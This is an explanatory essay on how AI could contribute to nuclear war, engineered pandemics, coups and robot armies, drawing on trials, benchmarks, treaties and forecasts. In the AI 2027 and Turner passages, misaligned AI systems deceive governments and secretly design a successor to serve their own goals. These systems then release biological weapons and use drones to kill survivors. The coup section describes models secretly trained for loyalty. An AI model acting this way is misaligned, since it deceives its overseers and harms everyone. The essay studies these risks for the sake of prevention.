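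Modernisation could make nuclear command systems easier to break into. The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command and communications equipment, as Agahi notes, and newer systems tend to have more software and more connections. AI may also help defenders find the flaws first. An intruder might not need launch codes to start a nuclear war. If a nuclear power's satellites and communications failed during a crisis, its leaders might take this for the start of an attack and launch their weapons while they still could.

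### Finding hidden forces

AI could also make nuclear war more likely while working exactly as its owners intend. Nuclear powers hide part of their arsenal in submarines or on trucks so that they can strike back after a surprise attack. As long as those weapons stay hidden, an enemy gains little by striking first, and their owner can wait when an alarm sounds. If AI could locate them by combining satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals, the owner would be under pressure to launch them before they were destroyed. The other side, knowing this, might strike first.

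American planners call disabling missiles before they take off "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the Army and Navy, and reports that the military is increasingly building AI into the systems that predict a launch. Based on government documents and contracts, the article predicts that the AI used to target Iran's leaders will be applied to the nuclear arsenal next. But hitting buildings and people in a country without nuclear weapons is much easier than finding submarines in the open ocean. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss the possibility that future AI could make the oceans "transparent".

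The main safeguard is that an attacker has to find almost all of a country's nuclear weapons. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a 99% chance for each, it is about 90%. A single surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads. Countries that keep only one submarine on patrol have much less protection, because an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each submarine has a 90% chance of destroying all of those at sea. Long before the technology works, a government may also suspect that its enemy can find its submarines and act on that fear.

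Keeping a human in control would not prevent a first strike, because a leader with accurate information and ample authority may still fire first, and may even be reasoning correctly. Limits on arsenals and on attacks against early-warning systems would help more, but governments are moving away from such limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, and China has been adding about 100 warheads a year since 2023 (Sethi and Samudra, *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, 2026).

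### Official promises of human control

On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the decision but not the warning on which a person bases it, so both states could keep the promise while a machine supplied all the information their leaders relied on. France and Britain have a broader policy, which requires human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. UN General Assembly members noted this policy in their resolution.

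The resolution demands human control over all nuclear command, control and communications, and urges nuclear states to publish policies on how they will ensure it. The UN General Assembly passed it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia had both opposed it in committee. Klare links the American vote to the Trump administration's dislike of international controls on AI. The US delegation also rejected a companion resolution on military AI in general, objecting to a "global governance regime" for a critical technology. Neither vote withdrew the promise the United States had made with China.

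Governments made little progress in 2026 toward an agreement to keep nuclear command under human control. Proposals for such control at first had unusually broad support at the April and May conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Sethi and Samudra, but negotiators dropped the reference to human control after Russia called it unnecessary. The conference ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip, which may be right, but they name only Russia as an objector.

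In June, UN members held their first meeting on military AI under UN auspices, an informal three-day exchange in Geneva (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). At a conference in early December, the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear powers to ensure human control of all weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

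Even a universal promise would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missile silos but no state will let a rival read the software in its warning centre. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the principle into working safeguards. States could, for example, keep one warning channel free of AI, or refuse to launch on a warning that only one kind of sensor supports. Each state would benefit from following such rules even if no other state could verify that it did.

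### How many people would die

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Burning cities would send up soot, and if enough of it rose above the rain clouds it would stay there for years, dim the sun and ruin harvests. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia et al., 2022) combined climate models with models of crops and fisheries, and estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. For a war between India and Pakistan, the estimates ranged from about 250 million to over two billion deaths, depending on the number and size of the weapons.

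These numbers depend on many assumptions, and researchers disagree most about the soot. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. They thought significant global cooling was highly unlikely after a war of that size. Robock and others objected that the simulated area contained too little fuel. Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that the effect on climate depends heavily on how much fuel the burning areas contain, which gives some support to both sides. The dissenting studies simulated a regional war, so they don't show that a war with thousands of larger weapons would be harmless to the climate.

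More recent crop research still projects severe losses after the largest war. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi et al., 2025) estimated that it would cut world maize production by about 80%, and that damage to the ozone layer would raise the loss to 87%. It also found that farmers could recover part of the loss by switching to varieties that mature quickly in the cold.

Most analysts nevertheless expect survivors, as RAND's team did. Even under the five-billion estimate, which assumes that international food trade stops, between two and three billion people would survive. The cooling would be uneven. Australia and New Zealand are far from most likely targets, have oceans that moderate their climate and grow much more food than their people eat. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter*, identified several island countries that could probably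 keep feeding their populations. The cooling would also fade as the soot cleared over about a decade.

The models leave out factors that could make matters worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, epidemics, and fighting over the remaining food. These could kill hundreds of millions more people and might end industrial civilisation in many places. But to cause extinction, they would have to destroy every community that could still feed itself, including remote ones that never depended much on trade.

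## Engineered pathogens

A nuclear war would probably spare remote communities that can feed themselves. Infected people could carry a contagious disease to those communities, and whoever released it would not need an arsenal. This is partly why RAND's team found disease harder than nuclear war to rule out as a cause of extinction.

No outbreak is known to have been caused by people using AI, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have tested how well AI models answer questions about viruses, observed people trying to use the models in a laboratory, and written scenarios of possible attacks.

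### The steps of an attack

An attacker would have to get through six steps, and AI would not help equally with all of them:

- Intent: a person or an AI system has to aim at starting an epidemic.
- Design: the attacker picks an existing pathogen or alters one. AI can summarise the scientific literature, and specialised programs called biological design tools can propose new genetic sequences.
- Materials: the attacker needs genetic material and equipment. AI could help plan the purchases, but suppliers can check who is buying and what they want.
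- Laboratory work: the attacker has to turn the materials into a working pathogen. AI can explain procedures and suggest why an experiment failed. The main obstacle is tacit knowledge, practical skill learned by doing, which written instructions do not convey.
- Production: the attacker must make enough of the pathogen and keep it usable. No published study has tested whether AI helps with this.
- Release: the pathogen has to infect enough people before anyone notices and responds.

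Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than with their other tools alone. A chatbot that explains a textbook gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same explanation online.

### Tests on paper

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical judgement as well as textbook knowledge. Its 322 questions cover why experiments with viruses go wrong and how to fix them. About three dozen leading experts answered parts of the test and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices who used language models scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, about as well as teams of top virologists.

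The novices beat the average expert but scored only about half as high as models working alone. The novices used models from mid-2025, which may explain some of the gap. The rest suggests that people without training don't know what to ask or don't recognise a good answer.

The novices' score comes from a study by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, which covered eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate overall as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI could improve by that ratio and still get most answers wrong, for example if their accuracy rose from 5% to 21%.

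Earlier trials had found much less uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 teams worked with either the web alone or the web and a language model, and the model made no significant difference. Anthropic also found no significant uplift that year in a trial with 30 experts. In a later controlled trial, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks and scoring differed too much to compare these results directly, but on paper models seem to have gone from adding little to adding a good deal in about two years.

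### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence.

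Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show whether AI helped.

The people with AI did have higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

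The trial was too small for how hard the tasks turned out to be. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but only nine participants in total did. With so few successes, they calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Even small advantages matter because they can multiply across steps. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success in all three would be about 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). The trial found no such effect, but it could easily have missed one.

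In some ways the participants had it easier than a real attacker would. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, had nothing to hide, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas an attacker could take years. Luca Righetti, a senior author, thinks people should not dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded at all.

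### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Many people took the result to confirm that tacit knowledge protects us, and some of the evidence supports this view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn practical skills better by watching someone work than by reading. Participants who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

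But some participants failed because they chose the wrong materials or method, not because they lacked manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. To assemble their DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces, a computational task. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right pieces, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded in the task. Many of the 56, however, had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, and the 12 successes are 41% of that group.

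The true success rate for the manual work may be lower than 41%, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the distinction between bad advice and poor manual skill matters because a new model can quickly correct the advice, while manual skill improves only with practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the original trial, planned a follow-up for later in 2026.

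The protection that manual skills give depends on which skills an attacker needs. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that someone can learn basic laboratory techniques within days under supervision or within weeks alone, but needs weeks to months to learn a whole procedure and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. The 2025 trial partly supports this. Among novices without AI, more than half learned to grow cells, but only one in 15 completed the core sequence.

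### Newer models and trained users

Trials with 2026 models are few and small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one by the developer Reflection. Novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either an early version of Reflection's Beam model or the rival Kimi K3, and Reflection scored their plans on 14 things a workable procedure would need. It concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The trial is weak evidence for that conclusion because it had only a handful of participants, one of whom was an extreme outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The comparison between Beam and Kimi K3 is better suited to showing whether a new model adds to the risk from existing ones.

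Current AI agents also have trouble deciding what to do next in real research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five agents on 20 decisions in drug discovery and genomics, giving them the records and asking for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an equally sensible alternative could lose marks. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge they needed.

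It usually takes an expert to give that hint, which may be why Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people with advanced biology degrees to gain more from AI than beginners do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even basic university training may help people ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, AI could help a large group of people. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

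In Anthropic's own tests, people with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster on complex virology procedures, and wrote better ones, than people with only the internet, but every procedure contained an error serious enough to make it fail. The company's evaluators also found that the models encouraged unworkable ideas when experts proposed them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, sees a paradox in that someone who needs the model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. The paradox is weaker for experts, who need less help and can catch more of the errors.

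An attacker might also try to get round the need for tacit knowledge by leaving the manual work to robots. In a test described in *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully assembled DNA. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks also connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, where it helped to design more than 36,000 experiments and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. People chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the materials, according to *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Robots may well reduce the need for manual skill, but the companies that own such laboratories can see what their customers order and refuse it, so an attacker would have to hide what the order was for.

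### Developers' thresholds and blocked requests

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel ones. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a safety report that accompanies a release), the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra is closer to CB-1, since it concerns help for novices in creating known threats.

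These judgements are partly precautionary. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker finding than evidence that the models have given such help, and outsiders can seldom check how a company reached its judgement. One step towards outside scrutiny is SecureBio's review of the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. SecureBio calls the review the first of its kind.

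Anthropic's September disclosure of blocked requests, including the chikungunya proposal, is a different sort of evidence because it shows that some people do ask AI models for dangerous help. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that the company described attempts by bad actors to get help with research that could have led to biological weapons. It is much harder to know whether any of them meant to hurt anyone or could have completed the remaining steps. The count is also incomplete, since a company can block only what it notices and can't see what people do with models that run on their own computers.

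### AI-designed viruses and the screening of DNA

Chatbots mostly help people do what experts already know how to do, but biological design tools could in principle produce something new. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute trained AI models on vast collections of DNA and had them write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* reports that the team made and tested 285 of the designs, and 16 worked. Some of the new viruses reproduced faster than the natural virus they were based on. One contained a protein from a distantly related virus that human engineers had tried and failed to make work in that natural virus.

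This shows that AI can design a working virus that no one has seen before. That is a real advance, but it is still far from designing a pandemic. The natural virus has only about 5,400 letters of DNA, the successful designs were its close relatives, and 94% of the designs failed. The researchers could also test the designs cheaply in bacteria. Someone trying to make a disease that spread easily among people and killed most of them would have no comparable test, and would have to trust the design or experiment on people.

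A designed pathogen can't harm anyone until someone makes its DNA, so biosecurity experts focus much of their effort on the companies that sell DNA. These companies can compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. In 2025 a team at Microsoft used AI to design 76,000 altered sequences to show that such alterations could get past this screening. The team made none of them, partly because someone might have seen this as developing a weapon, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The US standard was due to switch on 13 October 2026 from screening sequences by resemblance to screening them by function. Eleven days earlier, the government had not yet issued its promised guidance on how to comply, according to Ram (2026) in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*.

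Then, on 5 November, the United States made a voluntary practice mandatory for some buyers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that scientists with federal funding must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers who verify their customers and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford calls this real progress but doubts that the agency in charge will have enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy but points out that it covers only researchers who receive federal funds, who are unlikely to include a terrorist.

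The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress should close this gap. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January would make all gene-synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. American law does not bind suppliers abroad, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks many would adopt the same checks to keep access to American customers.

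Screening gets so much attention because it could stop an attacker whom AI had helped at every earlier step. RAND thinks no single safeguard is enough, and would combine screening with restricted access to models, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new British AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

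### Reasons for doubt

Some sceptics say that would-be attackers can learn little from models that they could not find with a search engine. The 2024 trials support this view, and Hong's trial gives it some support too. Later digital trials weaken it, as does, to a lesser degree, the discovery that some of the bad advice in Hong's trial came from faults that newer models lack. Until someone publishes a large laboratory trial with 2026 models, it is reasonable to think that uplift for novices has grown since 2025 and to be quite unsure how much.

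Other sceptics say that those who could make such a weapon don't want one, because a contagious disease would infect friends as well as enemies and eventually spread back to the country that released it. But people able to make biological weapons have not always refrained from making or using them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

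People who want to kill on a massive scale have usually lacked the skill to do it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, had trained scientists and money in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. It turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult's history is good evidence that tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle, and also that some groups would use biological weapons if they could. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could give such people the knowledge they lack, according to Adevărul's *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea*.

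The best reply to the argument from restraint is that AI could give many more people the skills to make a pathogen. Those skills have been rare, and most people who have them also have careers and colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one capable person in a million would try to start a pandemic. If 100,000 people are capable, the expected number of attempts is 0.1. If AI raises the number of capable people to ten million, the expected number is ten, even though nobody has become more malicious. The argument from restraint also doesn't apply in the same way to a misaligned AI system, which can't catch the disease, though it would still risk losing the people who keep its computers running.

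*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses an interview in which Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, gives a more general reason for doubt, which is that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. He argues that those who fear AI-made bioweapons overstate a manageable risk. AI will speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, but an attacker chooses when to begin, and defenders may need months to test and manufacture a vaccine after they have designed it.

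### A fictional outbreak

The Nuclear Threat Initiative presented a scenario at the Munich Security Conference that illustrates the harm such a delay could do. According to Adevărul's account, a dissident group called Kill-9 sets up a company with all the right permits and uses AI to alter a respiratory virus so that it attacks the nervous system. Within weeks of the first unusual cases, the disease has infected 54,712 people in 13 countries and killed 821. The World Health Organization declares a pandemic emergency once there are more than 360,000 cases and nearly 10,000 deaths. A vaccine developed with the help of AI arrives a little over a year after the outbreak began, by which time more than 850 million people have caught the virus and 60 million have died.

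The scientists involved called the scenario realistic and highly plausible given current and near-future technology. They deliberately left out how the group spread the virus.

An exercise like this can show where a response would be slow. In this one, the front company passes every paperwork check, and hospitals run short of ventilators long before there is a vaccine. Officials who have worked through the story may fix some of these problems before a real outbreak. But its authors assumed that the group would succeed in altering the virus and that one in ten infections would lead to a paralysing illness. The 60 million deaths follow from assumptions like these, so they can't be evidence that the assumptions are right. Supporting them would require laboratory evidence of the kind Hong and colleagues set out to collect, and theirs concerned beginners working with a harmless virus.

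### From catastrophe to extinction

The sixty million deaths in the exercise would be horrific, but they would amount to less than 1% of humanity. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as catastrophes from which humanity could recover. The world had less than a quarter of its present population in 1918, so the influenza killed a share of humanity several times larger than the pandemic in the exercise would.

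Forecasts of catastrophe can mislead in the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts. On average, they gave a more than 10% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical precautions. In that survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,300 worldwide.

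By RAND's arithmetic, a pathogen could be much worse than any in history and still leave far too many survivors to cause extinction. To kill the rest, it would have to overcome any unusual resistance they had before anyone found a defence. LeCun's point about countermeasures is therefore a much stronger argument against extinction than against a pandemic. A vaccine that came a year late would be too late for tens of millions of people, but it would prevent extinction if it protected one large community in time. An island that closed its ports early and kept them closed would also prevent extinction.

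AI assistance to novices therefore mainly increases the risk of catastrophe, rather than extinction. A beginner who copied a known virus would be extremely dangerous, but known viruses leave most of their victims alive or spread too poorly to reach everyone. Extinction would require an advance in design that no published experiment has approached, probably several pathogens, and an organisation able to release them worldwide. A state programme might one day manage this, though a state would have strong reasons not to.

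A superintelligent AI might be able to carry out such an attack and have no reason to hold back. In RAND's scenario, however, people carry out the attack, so the AI would have to deceive or hire them, or control laboratories that run without them. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, told The Telegraph that an AI could hardly do all this alone at present. He thinks an AI with enough control could make a biological weapon, kill most of humanity and then hunt down the survivors with drones. In his account, the disease doesn't have to kill everyone, but the AI needs armed machines that can search every inhabited valley and island.

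## Robot armies and autonomous weapons

Armies in 2026 have millions of small armed drones, but people fly nearly all of them, and the drones that Turner imagines hunting survivors through every valley do not exist. People also install and repair factory robots. Much of the risk depends on whether machines could replace these people. Rulers have always needed soldiers and workers who could refuse to obey, so a machine army would remove one of the oldest limits on power. An AI that meant to outlive humanity would also need some way to do physical work, since, as RAND's team pointed out, it would have to keep running without human maintainers.

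### Soldiers and workers who refuse

In March 1920 soldiers backing Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin, and the elected government fled. Hardly anyone fought them, but workers across Germany went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

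*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group seize power without anyone else's cooperation. A head of state could insist that military AI systems obey him personally, whatever the law requires. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and it would remain loyal to them in every ministry and army that adopted it. A group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan the takeover, break into computers and design weapons.

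People staging a coup with AI would not need enough robots to defeat a whole army. In most coups, the plotters seize a few buildings in the capital while other military units wait to see who is winning. Such a coup could therefore happen with far fewer robots than a war between machines and humanity would require.

However, a coup in one country is not an existential catastrophe. Dictatorships usually end because the dictator dies, the army splits or a foreign power invades. An army of machines might never split and could serve the dictator's chosen heir, but it would not prevent an invasion by another country with its own machines. The group that seized power would have to dominate the world to make its rule permanent.

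People who used AI-controlled weapons to stage a coup might also lose control of those weapons. A commenter on Davidson and colleagues' summary of their report argues that such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust AI to overpower other people and could hardly use people to supervise it at the same time.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to build military AI that refuses to take part in a coup. This is in tension with the usual advice on loss of control, which is to make AI systems easy to correct, because a machine that can refuse a general's orders might refuse good ones. One compromise is a machine that may decline to shoot but never resists being switched off. This would stop a plotter who could only give orders, but not one who could also retrain the machines that declined.

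### The robot build-up in "AI 2027"

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which AI systems exterminate people without anyone staging a coup. By the middle of 2028, an American company's system, Agent-5, is far smarter than any human and advises most senior officials. It convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same case to the Chinese government about America. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules.

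People do much of the building at first. They move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of each factory. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the American and Chinese AI systems agree in 2029 to give way to a joint successor. It is supposed to serve both countries, but the systems have secretly designed it to serve their own goals. People can see by then that the machines would win any fight, and they grow more trusting with every week that passes without one. In mid-2030 the robot economy needs the land that people live on. The successor releases a dozen biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the delay by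 saying that AI could move against humans once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

So disease causes most of the deaths in this story, as in Turner's, and the robots make it safe for the AI to kill people. Any doubt that a pathogen could infect almost everyone applies here too.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 22 times the 542,000 or so new industrial robots that the International Federation of Robotics counted as installed worldwide in 2024. The scenario allows roughly half a year for most of this increase. In the scenario, AI would convert existing factories, as governments did in the Second World War. The metal for 12 million robots is no great obstacle, since the world already makes around 90 million motor vehicles a year. The wartime record partly supports the projected speed. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940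 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every year for four years. At that pace, a 22-fold rise would take about four and a half years.

AI 2027 also suggests that a robot economy could double in about a year without trading with people, noting that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less time than that. But a car factory doesn't build new car factories, and it buys steel, chips and machine tools from thousands of other firms. An economy that doubled by itself would have to double all of those too, along with the mines and power stations that supply them. AI 2027 acknowledges that its account of the strategy of an AI smarter than its writers is guesswork. By the time it was published in 2025, lead author Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028.

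### Three degrees of autonomy

Headlines about "AI drones" often fail to distinguish three degrees of autonomy:

- Remote control: a pilot watches a video feed and steers the drone until it hits. If the enemy jams the signal, the drone usually crashes.
- Guided final approach: a pilot chooses the target, and software steers the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, where jamming tends to be worst.
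- Full target selection: people choose an area and launch the drone, and its software finds something there to attack.

Strictly speaking, a drone is an autonomous weapon only if it selects its targets entirely by itself. In Ukraine, where both sides rely on drones more than any earlier army did, most drones were still remotely controlled in 2024. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones that year, of which only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance.

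The share has probably risen since. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine. These are still aids to a pilot. Drones with machine vision generally need an operator to identify the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard describes automatic tracking, assisted navigation and guidance onto a target, but nothing he would call an independent killer robot.

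Ukrainian forces keep a person in charge of the decision to fire partly because the software makes mistakes. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee recalls a system that classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but those who saw the error concluded they could not leave such decisions to a machine. The interviewee calls this a matter of safety more than ethics. If so, the restraint may not last. Recognition software will improve, and a commander who is sure that none of his own troops are in an area has little reason to worry about this kind of error.

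Fully autonomous drones may already have killed people. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed, which seems right because the public evidence is the word of a man who supplies drones.

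Even if the story is true, the software's task was fairly simple. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes drones set to destroy anything in a given area, which does not require them to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Landmines have killed people without a further human decision for more than a century, but these drones would be new in that they search for their targets.

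It is also unclear what Russia has fielded. The CSIS paper says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. A few pages later, it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Perhaps the V2U can choose its own targets but not reliably, which would fit both statements.

Armies that use drones still depend on people, who could refuse to take part. According to CSIS, a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

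### How many machines there are

President Zelensky claimed in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* estimate that it made about 4 million in 2025 and could make 5 or 6 million in 2026. The defence ministry planned for a little over 7 million in 2026. 24 Канал's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026) adds that the factories could make that many but nobody knew who would pay for them, so the higher figures may describe capacity more than output.

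Drone production is clearly growing. In October 2026, Ukraine's defense ministry announced that its drone deliveries so far that year were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia produces between 1.2 and 1.8 million drones a year.

Most of these drones are small, run on batteries and can fly only a few tens of kilometres. Ukraine makes far fewer that could reach a distant city, about 300 a day in August 2026, with plans for 1,000 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026). At 300 a day, it would make about 110,000 a year. Many attack drones also destroy themselves when they hit a target. Ten million drones would be one for every 830 people on Earth, and each would have to find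 its victims. Ukraine has sent millions of drones against a Russian force of several hundred thousand without driving it out. The scattered survivors of a pandemic would be much less able than soldiers to dig in, jam signals and get reinforcements, but the war still shows how hard it is to clear people from the ground with drones.

Robots that could do human work are much rarer. Factories around the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, but most were arms that stand in one place and repeat a programmed task. Figures for humanoid robots come largely from the companies that sell them. *2030 human robot coexistence economic model*, an unsigned compilation, lists more than 1,000 of Tesla's Optimus robots at work inside the company in early 2026, and a target of 30,000 a year by 2028 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas. It also reports that a robot from the start-up Figure loaded more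 than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant, or a little over one part a minute. This work is useful, but much simpler than repairing a power station.

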